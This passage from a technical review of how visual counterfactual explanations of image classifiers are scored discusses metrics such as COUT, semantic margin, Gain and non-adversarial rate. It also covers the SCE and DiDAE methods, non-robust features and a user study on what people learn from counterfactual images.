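Some attributes naturally change together, as raised cheekbones do with a smile. The protocol therefore also includes a score called CD, which penalizes edits that depart from the correlations in the training data. The method that changes the fewest attributes may not have the best CD. On CelebA smiles, FiRe changed the fewest attributes, 1.71 on average, with a CD of 2.59. ACE with L2 changed 2.77 and had the best CD, 1.56.

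Hvilshøj and colleagues replace the count with a graded score for each attribute $l$, the Label Variation Score:

$$\mathrm{LVS}_l=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(o_l(x_i)\,\|\,o_l(x_i')\big).$$

Here $o_l$ gives a separate classifier's probabilities for that attribute, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. A reader can then decide which changes are acceptable. For example, adding make-up to a face may reasonably change "wearing lipstick" but should not change "smiling".

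### Two scores called COUT

Khorram and Fuxin proposed COUT in 2022 to measure how efficiently an edit changes the classifier's answer. The procedure copies the counterfactual's pixels into the original in $T$ batches, starting with the pixels that changed most. After batch $j$, let $D_j$ be the target-class probability minus the original-class probability. The score is the area under this curve:

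$$\mathrm{COUT}=\frac1T\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\frac{D_j+D_{j+1}}{2}.$$

COUT ranges from −1 to 1. With two classes and ten batches, an edit scores 0.9 if its first batch moves the classifier from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in the other. If the probability shifts evenly across the batches, the edit scores 0, even though the final image changes the prediction just as much. COUT therefore gives higher scores to changes concentrated in a few pixels, and an attack on a few pixels would also score well.

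COUT also rewards overconfidence. If the target probability never exceeds 0.85, $D_j$ never exceeds 0.70, and neither does COUT. *FiRe*, whose method stops at 0.85, reports a COUT of 0.62 on CelebA-HQ smiles. Without that rule, COUT rose to 0.66 while FID worsened from 2.0 to 3.5. In the MaskDiME experiments, Guo and colleagues got their highest COUT, 0.96, from strong guidance without masks, but those images had visible artefacts and an FID of 15.9. The full method had a COUT of 0.87 and an FID of 0.71.

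Zaher and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity:

$$\mathrm{COUT}=\frac{\Delta f_t}{\|\Delta h\|_2+\epsilon}.$$

$\Delta f_t$ is the change in the target class's score before the conversion to probabilities, $\Delta h$ is the change in the classifier's second-to-last layer, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They interpret a high value as a small, concentrated change in that layer. But if the last layer is linear, with weights $w_t$ for the target class, then $\Delta f_t=w_t\cdot\Delta h$. Apart from $\epsilon$, the score becomes

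$$\mathrm{COUT}=\|w_t\|_2\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w_t$ and $\Delta h$. The size of the change cancels out, so an edit twice as large in the same direction gets the same score. The maximum goes to an edit that moves the features straight along the target weights, and an adversarial attack can do this as well as a meaningful edit.

### Scores from robust features

Zaher and colleagues adopt R-FID from Alfarra and colleagues. It keeps the FID formula but uses an adversarially trained Inception network, which is meant to stop patterns too faint for people to see from improving the score.

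Their semantic margin tests whether a counterfactual lies among real images of its target class. It uses the features $\varphi$ of a robust Inception-V3, a version of the Inception network. For each counterfactual, it takes the 16 nearest training images in the target class and the 16 nearest outside it. With $d_{\text{tgt}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ as the average distances to these two groups,

$$m(x')=d_{\text{other}}(x')-d_{\text{tgt}}(x').$$

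A positive margin means the counterfactual is closer to the target class. By the triangle inequality, moving the features by a distance $r$ changes each average by at most $r$, so the margin changes by at most $2r$. An invisible perturbation that barely moves the robust features therefore leaves the margin of an ordinary cat image negative, whatever label the classifier now gives it.

A larger margin is not always better, however. If all cats lie at 0 on a line and all dogs at 1, an image at position $s$ has a margin of $2s-1$. The smallest change that moves a cat to the midpoint therefore gives it a margin of zero. A margin well above zero shows that the image belongs with the dogs, but the image may also have changed more than necessary.

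The manifold alignment score (MAS) compares the change with the directions available to the generator at the original code. If $v$ is the change in pixels or features and $P$ projects onto the tangent plane there, the score is

$$s=\frac{\|Pv\|_2^2}{\|v\|_2^2}.$$

On a circle, two points 10 degrees apart score 0.99, two points 90 degrees apart score 0.5, and opposite points score 0, even though all of them lie exactly on the circle. So a low score can result from a long path along a curved manifold, and a small enough adversarial step in latent space will score close to 1.

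Two methods that give useless explanations help to compare the scores. One adds an invisible perturbation that flips the classifier's label, and the other discards the original image and returns a random photograph of the target class.

| Score | Invisible perturbation | Random photograph of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Perfect | Nearly perfect |
| FID against the originals | Usually near zero | Good, if both classes are equally common |
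| FID or R-FID against the target class | Usually poor | As good as for real photographs |
| Pixel distance, LPIPS, R-LPIPS | Usually near zero | Poor |
| Face similarity | Near 1 | Low |
| Attributes changed | Usually few | Usually many |
| Semantic margin | Usually negative | Usually positive |

Both methods could pass an evaluation that uses only flip rate and FID against the original images. Adding one score for closeness and one for membership of the target class detects both failures.

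### The AFHQ results

Zaher and colleagues report the following averages for animal photographs with a StyleGAN2 generator. Lower is better for FID, R-FID and the two LPIPS scores, and higher is better for the rest. They use their own version of COUT.

| Score | REVISE | Plain latent descent | RSGD | RSGD-C | PCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 98% | 92% | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| FID | 18.5 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
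| R-FID | 50.1 | 46.7 | 37.8 | 28.3 | 9.1 |
| LPIPS | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| R-LPIPS | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| COUT | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Semantic margin | −0.48 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| MAS, pixels | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| MAS, standard features | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MAS, robust features | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

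REVISE has the highest flip rate, 98%, but the lowest margin. On average, its images stayed closer to other classes than to the target class in robust features. PCG has a slightly lower flip rate, 95%, and a margin of 0.74. The difference in margin supports the claim that flip rate alone does not show whether an image has moved into its new class.

REVISE's LPIPS of 0.85 and R-LPIPS of 0.67 again suggest visible damage, so its average margin of −0.48 does not show that its images are invisible attacks. The average could also come from a mix of some good counterfactuals and many poor ones. The share of images with a positive margin would be more informative.

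The margins of RSGD and RSGD-C, 0.03 and 0.05, are harder to interpret because a margin near zero could come from either a minimal counterfactual or an unconvincing blend of two animals. Both have LPIPS values of about 0.6, which suggests that the changes are not minimal.

PCG has the best FID, 8.3, and RSGD-C is second with 12.7. On R-FID, which uses features from a robust network, they score 9.1 and 28.3, so the ratio between them grows from 1.5 to 3.1. Zaher and colleagues conclude that the competing methods' standard FID scores are partly due to patterns that robust networks don't respond to. The result is consistent with this explanation, but the two scores come from feature spaces with different scales. Computing both scores between two sets of real dog images would show what a good value is for each. The clearest evidence that the choice of network matters is that REVISE scores better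 than plain latent descent on FID but worse on R-FID.

The size of PCG's margin is also somewhat uncertain. In a separate comparison of network layers, again with StyleGAN2 on AFHQ, the default configuration had a margin of 0.42 and an R-FID of 7.1. The two tests may have used different images or settings. Both margins are far above those of the rival methods, so the ranking seems more reliable than the exact figure.

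### When a method and its score share a metric

The alignment rows show how strongly a score can favour a method that uses the same kind of metric. RSGD, whose metric is based on pixels, scores highest in pixels. RSGD-C uses the explained classifier's features and scores almost as high as PCG in standard features. PCG takes its metric from a robust network and scores far higher than the other two in robust features.

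Scoring with a second robust network, as Zaher and colleagues did, reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because both networks are probably insensitive to similar patterns.

The circularity affects some scores more than others. R-LPIPS measures almost the same thing that PCG minimises, so a low value is expected. The semantic margin is less circular, because PCG's energy term pulls the counterfactual back towards the original cat in robust features, which lowers its margin as a dog. The objective therefore does not automatically produce a high margin, though PCG gains an advantage by starting from a real dog. FID and LPIPS use standard networks, so they provide evidence from outside the robust features, and PCG leads on them by factors of 1.5 and 2.5.

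An image can have a low robust distance and still be adversarial. Robust features barely respond to invisible perturbations, so an attack that makes only invisible changes would have an R-LPIPS close to zero, better than PCG's 0.17.

The semantic margin would detect the attack, but it can also reject a genuine counterfactual. For example, if the robust network ignores a faint lesion, adding that lesion to an image of a healthy leaf will not move it towards the images of diseased leaves.

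### Experiments on the scores themselves

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested whether common scores prefer good counterfactuals. They compared three ways of making them:

- Wachter's search over pixels, which makes small and unrealistic changes.
- A pixel search guided by an autoencoder. They expected better images from it, but in most cases these looked no better than those from Wachter's search.
- An invertible network that both classifies and generates images, and makes larger, more realistic changes.

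One of the datasets, FakeMNIST, has a known answer. Its digits have random labels, and a strip of ten pixels in the top-left corner is coloured according to the label. A correct counterfactual should change the strip and leave the digit alone.

On simple data, most scores worked as intended. On more complex data, several gave good values to tiny changes that resembled adversarial perturbations. FID was one of them, possibly because the feature network filtered the changes out or because they hardly affected the averages. This version of FID used a small network with the same architecture as the classifier being explained. Hvilshøj and colleagues expect the same result with the usual Inception network.

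A score called IM1 had similar trouble. It uses two autoencoders, $A_t$ trained on the target class and $A_o$ trained on the original class, and compares how well they reproduce the counterfactual:

$$\mathrm{IM1}(x')=\frac{\|x'-A_t(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'-A_o(x')\|_2^2+\epsilon}.$$

A low IM1 value should mean that the image fits the target class better. But the value also depends on how easy each class is to reproduce and how the pixel values are scaled. On complex data, IM1 barely distinguished the three methods.

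The invertible network served as its own classifier, while the other two methods explained a separate convolutional network. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that some differences may therefore come from the architectures. They recommend reporting a realism score such as FID together with the Label Variation Score, which relies on other classifiers. Realistic counterfactuals did better than tiny perturbations on the Label Variation Score, but it would not detect a perturbation that also fools those other classifiers.

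### Whether to reward closeness

Bender and colleagues report no FID, LPIPS, face similarity or pixel distance. They object to FID because it scores a set of images, while a user has to understand a single explanation. They also object to closeness measures, because many small changes spread over an image can score well without explaining anything. They argue that a readable counterfactual changes one factor clearly.

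The objection to closeness is sound for distances that are small for faint, widespread changes, such as pixel L2. It is weaker against closeness in general, since the Mahalanobis distance in the two-feature example was large for the faint pattern and small for the raised mouth.

Bender and colleagues' choice of scores also suits their method, DiDAE, because a closeness score would penalize the size of its edits. DiDAE edits one component of an image's representation in a large pretrained network, then uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into an image. It moves the component to the highest or lowest value found in validation data. Bender and colleagues calculate the smaller step that would just reach the decision boundary, but they do not use it to set the size of the edit.

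In place of closeness, they measure how few meaningful features an edit changes. A separate network reduces each image to $d$ interpretable numbers, and $\Delta$ is the change in these numbers:

$$\text{Sparsity}=\frac{\sqrt d-\|\Delta\|_1/\|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

On CelebA, $d = 2$, and the two dimensions are blondness and maleness. Changing only blondness scores 1, and changing both equally scores 0. If maleness changes by a tenth as much as blondness, the score is 0.77. An edit that changes blondness but not maleness can still score 1 if it also ages the person, adds glasses and replaces the background, because the score doesn't measure those changes. A closeness score would reflect them, although it might not distinguish the necessary changes from the unnecessary ones.

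A second classifier confirmed that SCE, an earlier method from the same group, flipped 96.5% of the CelebA labels. But Bender and colleagues found that it often covered faces with unrealistic masks and textures. As a realism score, FID could be useful here because it might penalize such a common fault. They instead show every attempt by every method on sixteen randomly chosen faces. Such a display also reveals rare failures that an average hides, and other papers could add one with little effort.

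They acknowledge that the remaining scores can mislead. An adversarial pattern that transfers between classifiers can do well on every one of these scores, and returning the same example of the target class for every input would give a perfect flip rate. They therefore give the most weight to whether the counterfactuals help repair a classifier.

Closeness is better used as a second step, to choose among images that people already recognise as the target class. The closer image contains fewer changes that a viewer might wrongly blame for the new label. The closest image suits someone asking how much change is enough, but it is not always the most useful, because an exaggerated edit may make an unknown shortcut easier to notice.

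## Checking that a counterfactual shows what the classifier uses

A search that stays close to real photographs and measures distance in robust features tends to produce changes that people can name. These changes can still mislead people, because the classifier may also use patterns too faint to see. The counterfactual then shows only the part of the decision that people recognise. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks realistic and makes sense to people, and faithful if it reflects what the classifier uses.

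### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Tsipras and colleagues had invented a dataset in which many weak features together predict the label. Real photographs contain such features too, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed. They treat a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number with mean zero. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted small change $\delta$:

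$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To find out whether such features alone can teach a network anything about real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong to a person:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
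2. Change the pixels slightly until a standard classifier labels the photograph "cat".
3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network only on photographs made this way, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that, for example, labelled every dog a "cat". Under the fixed rule, the visible content points to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on it would do badly on the test.

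| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks had learned about real cats from images of dogs with a faint pattern added, so the pattern must carry information about cats. Choosing classes by a fixed rule gives stronger evidence than choosing them at random, because with random classes a small part of the accuracy can come from traces of visible features.

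The two-feature example shows how a large weight on a faint pattern can be correct. Suppose the two classes have means of $(1,\,0.001)$ and $(-1,\,-0.001)$, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 within each class. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean in the first class divided by its variance, which gives $(1,\,10)$. The faint pattern is weak evidence by itself, since its class means are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. But a hundred independent patterns like it would separate the classes as well as the mouth does.

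Not every adversarial example uses such features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then required each perturbation to fool the attacked network without fooling separately trained copies of it. Networks trained on these images reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about as good as guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such perturbations adversarial bugs because they exploit accidents in the weights of one network.

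The size of the perturbation affects whether an attack finds features specific to one network or features that other networks have also learned. Crawford and colleagues measured how far a successful attack moved the average output of four copies of the classifier, and compared this with the usual difference in that output between real images of the two classes. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the attacks moved the copies by less than a tenth of that difference. When the limit was 8/255, 0.2% did. Larger invisible changes therefore mostly use features that other networks have learned too.

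Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary adversarial images kept their target label 95.1% of the time, and bugs only 3.9%. Anyone can run this test on a counterfactual if the classifier was trained with such changes.

### Whether an explanation should include them

Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which impose human expectations on an explanation hide features that affect the model's predictions. They write that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features. The remedy would be to change how the model learns. A robust perceptual distance and a generator that cannot draw faint patterns both impose human expectations in this way.

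The argument for leaving the patterns out is that showing them does not help a viewer, who sees either no change or noise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, a 2021 reply, also suggests that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that normally occur together with visible ones. A counterfactual that draws a convincing dog's muzzle would then include the faint texture that belongs to it. The paper suggests that other non-robust features respond to dataset artefacts that have no link to anything visible. An auditor would want to know about these artefacts, but they are what a plausible counterfactual is most likely to omit.

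Such artefacts may or may not count as errors. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could recognise them. A faint pattern left by one hospital's scanner predicts disease only while that hospital treats sicker patients, but a pattern caused by the disease itself could be a previously unknown sign of it.

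Bender and colleagues took a position between the two in 2025. They value an ugly image that clearly reveals the features a classifier uses over a realistic one that does not. But they also want an explanation to follow the classifier's main trends and ignore local quirks, so they regard a flip that exploits a quirk as unfaithful even though the classifier responds to it. This is reasonable for adversarial bugs, which reveal little about how the network classifies ordinary photographs, but harder to defend for non-robust features, which contribute to its correct answers.

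One can at least note in an explanation that part of the change is invisible. In the two-feature example, a counterfactual at $(0.65,\,0.04)$ shows a clearly raised mouth and has a score of $0.65+0.4-1=0.05$, just past the boundary. Without the pattern, the score falls to −0.35 and the classifier gives the original label again. For a photograph, one can slightly blur both the original and the counterfactual, or add a little noise and remove it with a diffusion model, and then classify them again. If only the counterfactual's label changes, a faint pattern probably helped cause the original flip, although blurring can also remove fine detail that a person would see.

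### Planted shortcuts

Nobody knows in full what a classifier of ordinary photographs uses. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether counterfactuals reveal it. Bender and colleagues used three such datasets in 2025:

- **Square** contains artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The task is to tell whether the square is bright or dark. In the training images the background's brightness usually matches the label, and the network learns to use the background because it is larger and never moves.
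- **CelebA with a copyright tag** is the smile task described earlier, with the tag in the bottom right corner.
- **Camelyon17** asks whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. In the training images, all malignant samples come from one hospital and all benign samples from another, so the network can sort them by the colour of the stain.

The DiDAE experiments, described below, use a fourth dataset, CelebA-Blond, where the task is to classify hair colour. In 98% of the training images, hair colour can be predicted correctly from the person's sex.

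### Scores that use the known answer

The non-adversarial rate checks whether a flip depends on one particular set of weights. Bender and colleagues train a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the classifier's answers. The score is the share of successful flips that the copy reproduces:

$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{\text{counterfactuals that flip both the classifier and the copy}}{\text{counterfactuals that flip the classifier}} .$$

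Experiments by Crawford and colleagues show that this score detects adversarial bugs but can miss invisible changes that use non-robust features, because the copy is likely to learn the same features.

The rate also ignores failed attempts. ACE, which attacks the classifier through a diffusion model, flipped only 3.4% of the Square images, but all of those counterfactuals also flipped the copy, so its rate is 100%. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) therefore reports the non-adversarial flip rate, the share of all attempts that flip both the classifier and the copy.

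The dominant rate compares how often counterfactuals mainly change the classifier's dominant feature with how often the classifier relies on that feature. Suppose the classifier follows the background in 90% of the images where the background and the square indicate different classes. If the background is the main change in only 45% of the counterfactuals, the dominant rate is 45/90, or 50%. The rate exceeds 100% if counterfactuals mainly change the dominant feature more often than the classifier relies on it. The DiDAE evaluation replaces the dominant rate with a score called unbiasedness, which falls as the ratio moves away from 100% in either direction, so ratios of 50% and 200% both score 50%.

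Sparsity and diversity use a separate network that describes an image by a few meaningful numbers, such as how blond and how male a face looks. Let $\Delta$ be the change in these numbers. In the 2025 paper, sparsity is one minus the average size of the smaller changes divided by the largest change. If maleness changes a tenth as much as blondness, the score is 0.9. The later DiDAE formula gives 0.77 for the same edit, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. Diversity compares two counterfactuals of the same image:

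$$\text{Diversity}=1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2).$$

It is 0 if both change the same features in the same proportions, and 1 if they change unrelated features.

Gain measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A teacher that knows the right answers looks at each counterfactual. If the true feature has changed, for example if the smile has gone, the teacher discards the image. If only something else has changed, such as the tag, the image joins the training set with its original label. After retraining on the enlarged set,

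$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{1-\text{accuracy before}} .$$

The test images don't contain the planted correlation. If accuracy on them rises from 70% to 91%, the error falls from 30% to 9%, a Gain of 70%.

### SCE: searching on a smoothed copy

Staying on the data manifold does not prevent a search from exploiting small irregularities in the classifier's output. Bender and colleagues designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to avoid them:

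1. Train a copy of the classifier whose output varies smoothly. The copy learns to match the original on adversarially perturbed images and on blends of two images, and its units have no sharp kinks.
2. Add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, and take a gradient step that raises the copy's score for the target class.
3. Block any part of the step that repeats an earlier counterfactual of the same image. Bender and colleagues call this a lock. If the first counterfactual removed a bow tie, the second has to change something else.
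4. Reset parts of the image to their original pixels. ACE does this once at the end, whereas SCE does it after every step.
5. Stop when the original classifier, not the copy, gives the new label.

An L1 penalty also keeps the image close to the original. The next table shows the results for a ResNet-18 classifier on faces with the copyright tag. DiME and FastDiME are the earlier diffusion methods.

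| Score | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 88.5% | 57.5% | 34.0% | 94.0% |
| Non-adversarial rate | 12.4% | 14.8% | 55.9% | 100.0% |
| Dominant rate | 74.7% | 86.6% | 70.0% | 81.7% |
| Sparsity | 4.3% | 7.9% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| Diversity | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 30.9% |
| Gain | 3.0% | 8.3% | 37.8% | 69.6% |

Only 11% of DiME's attempts flipped both networks, compared with 94% of SCE's, even though DiME's flip rate was almost as high. FastDiME had the best dominant rate, but most of its flips did not carry over to the copy, so the dominant rate is a poor guide on its own.

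SCE has an advantage on the non-adversarial rate because it searches on one copy of the classifier and is scored on another. SCE also leads on the Gain, which does not share this circularity. Its lead is smaller on the same faces with a vision transformer as the classifier, where the scoring copy confirmed 63.9% of SCE's flips and the Gain was 30.9%, still about twice that of ACE. On faces without the tag, ACE had the higher non-adversarial rate, 98.0% against 92.6%, and the higher flip rate.

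Bender and colleagues also removed the parts of SCE one at a time, on the Square dataset.

| Version | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 74.8% | 32.8% |
| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| Without L1 penalty and repainting | 100.0% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 6.5% | 68.7% |
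| Without locks | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 7.4% | 89.9% |

Smoothing matters most here, since the search almost never succeeds without it. The L1 penalty and the repainting hardly affect whether the label flips, but without them the counterfactuals rarely concentrate on the background. The locks greatly increase diversity but add only 3.5 points of Gain. Square has only four varying factors, so the relative importance of these components may differ on faces.

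Smoothing could also hide any reliance the original classifier has on non-robust features, because training the copy on adversarially perturbed images discourages the copy from using them. The final check guarantees that the original classifier changes its answer, but a search guided by the copy is more likely to cause that change through visible features than a search guided by the classifier's own gradient.

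### DiDAE: editing one direction at a time

The DiDAE method, which Bender and colleagues presented in October 2026, edits one component of an image's representation $z$ instead of minimising a distance. Each component is a direction $v_k$ from a dictionary, with a coefficient $c_k$ that measures how strongly the image shows it. The edit moves this coefficient to its upper or lower limit $c_k'$:

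$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k .$$

A linear approximation of the classifier determines which of the two limits to use. When the diffusion model decodes $z'$, stored noise from the original image helps preserve that image's pose and layout.

The dictionary can come from labelled attributes, from the directions in which representations vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each representation with a few active directions out of many. The edits need no gradients, so DiDAE made about 14 counterfactuals per second on CelebA-Blond, compared with 0.02 for SCE. The next table gives the Gains.

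| Method | Square | CelebA-Blond | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 69.1% | 16.0% | −3.9% |
| ACE | 38.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| FastDiME | 66.3% | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| SCE | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.2% |
| DiDAE | 77.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% |

The DiDAE figures average four complete runs. SCE's figures for faces and tissue come from a single run each, and DiDAE's results on tissue had a standard deviation of 10 points, so its lead there is uncertain.

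The comparison on CelebA-Blond is also uneven because DiDAE's dictionary contained two directions fitted to the labels "blond hair" and "male", the true feature and the planted shortcut. SCE had to find the shortcut without such directions. On Square, a dictionary built without labels gave nearly the same Gain as a labelled one in a single run (78.2% against 79.2%), but no such comparison exists for the faces.

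DiDAE can also search a large public dictionary of directions for shortcuts. It first selects directions that help to predict the classifier's score, then edits images along each one and runs the real classifier on the results. A flip counts only if the label changes and the decoded image has moved in the intended direction. Bender and colleagues tested this on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, for which they had made water jets correlate with fireboats. Out of 6,144 directions, the water jet ranked first, with 92 confirmed flips. The linear approximation predicted 309 flips for another direction, but only 4 of them were confirmed.

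On unaltered ImageNet photographs of freight and passenger cars, the same procedure pointed to rail tracks as a shortcut. Retraining raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The evidence for this shortcut is weaker because the classifier had misclassified only 2 of the 45 test photographs with tracks, and the edits often redrew the whole scene, so something other than the tracks may have changed the label.

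### How far to trust Gain

Bender and colleagues warn that a perturbation that transfers between networks could do well on every score in their comparison except Gain. They believe the masks that SCE adds to faces are such perturbations and explain its high non-adversarial flip rate on CelebA-Blond (96.5%, against 58.9% for DiDAE).

The DiDAE paper acknowledges that its evaluation favours DiDAE. The network that measures attributes on CelebA learned from the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary, which helps DiDAE's scores on diversity, sparsity and unbiasedness. The paper reports finding no independent network reliable enough to replace it.

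Gain's final step avoids these problems by measuring accuracy on real test images. Bender and colleagues call Gain immune to meaningless edits because the classifier learns nothing from them. There is reason to doubt this, because an invisible perturbation leaves the smile in place, so the teacher keeps the image and adds it to the training data with its original label. Retraining on such images is a mild form of adversarial training, which can change what the classifier uses. A filter removes unusual images but may miss a faint pattern. It is not known how much Gain invisible perturbations alone would produce, but one control run could measure it.

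The published Gains for Square also vary a great deal.

| Method | SCE paper (2025) | Bender and Morik (2026) | DiDAE paper (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 8.8% | 66.3% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| SCE | 93.4% | 88.8% | 90.6% |

SCE is stable, while the other three depend heavily on the set-up. In the October experiments, DiME had a Gain of 69.1% although it flipped both networks for only 8.0% of the images. Bender and colleagues note that on simple data a few reasonable counterfactuals may be enough for a large improvement. A high Gain therefore shows that a set of counterfactuals contained something useful to a teacher who knew the answers, but not that a typical image in it explains anything.

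The planted shortcuts are all visible to people: a background, a tag, a person's sex, a stain, a jet of water. The experiments therefore test whether a method reveals cues that a viewer could recognise, but leave open whether it hides cues that people can't see. Tying a faint noise pattern to the label would test this directly. A method built on robust features would probably miss the pattern, and the experiment would show whether its images then suggest a false reason or contain no clear change.

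### What people learn from the images

Synthetic images let researchers check explanations against known factors without relying on another network's judgment. Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of such images in *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. Their code lets a user set how many attributes correlate and how strongly. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Target Class Matter?* that the benchmark's results come from a single synthetic dataset.

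Kareem and colleagues compared five methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with every possible target class, and found that plausibility scores often disagree. On MNIST, the method with the best IM1, the score based on two autoencoders, scored worst on a measure of whether neighbouring pixels have similar values, and one of its digits had a checkerboard in the corner. They also found that results depend on the target class, so testing with one convenient target can make a method look better than it is.

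Testing whether people draw the right conclusions from counterfactuals requires a study with people. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) created images of two imaginary animals that are built from blocks and differ in the position of their legs. They made the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks correlate with the class, but not the background or posture. The classifier was an invertible network, so it could produce the counterfactuals itself, without a separate generator that might add errors.

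Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation and judged whether each feature was relevant to the classifier. One group saw rows of counterfactuals, another saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score, and a third saw highlighted image regions that an algorithm had grouped into concepts. Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers.

| Feature | Relevant? | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with the sorted grid |
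|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All features | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), and the concepts did far worse, at 32.2%. Counterfactuals did help people find the colour shortcut, which was hard to see in the grid because both animals came in both colours. Sixt and colleagues had not planned the single-feature comparisons, so those differences are less certain than the overall result. The sorted grid takes almost no effort to make, and a new counterfactual method should have to beat it.

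The errors about the background came from the counterfactuals. A separate network measured how much each feature changed along a row, on a scale from 0 to 1. The legs changed by 0.66 on average and the background by 0.045. Even so, 21 participants noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. The background did have a small effect, since changing it alone flipped 2.6% of the classifier's answers, though in no consistent direction.

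This result supports keeping some penalty on unnecessary changes, although Bender and colleagues reject closeness scores, which are one such penalty. People treated a slight, consistent tint as evidence, and a counterfactual that exaggerates one feature can easily add such a tint. The study used simple artificial images, and Bender and colleagues say their own evaluation still lacks a blinded study of unselected counterfactuals from every method.
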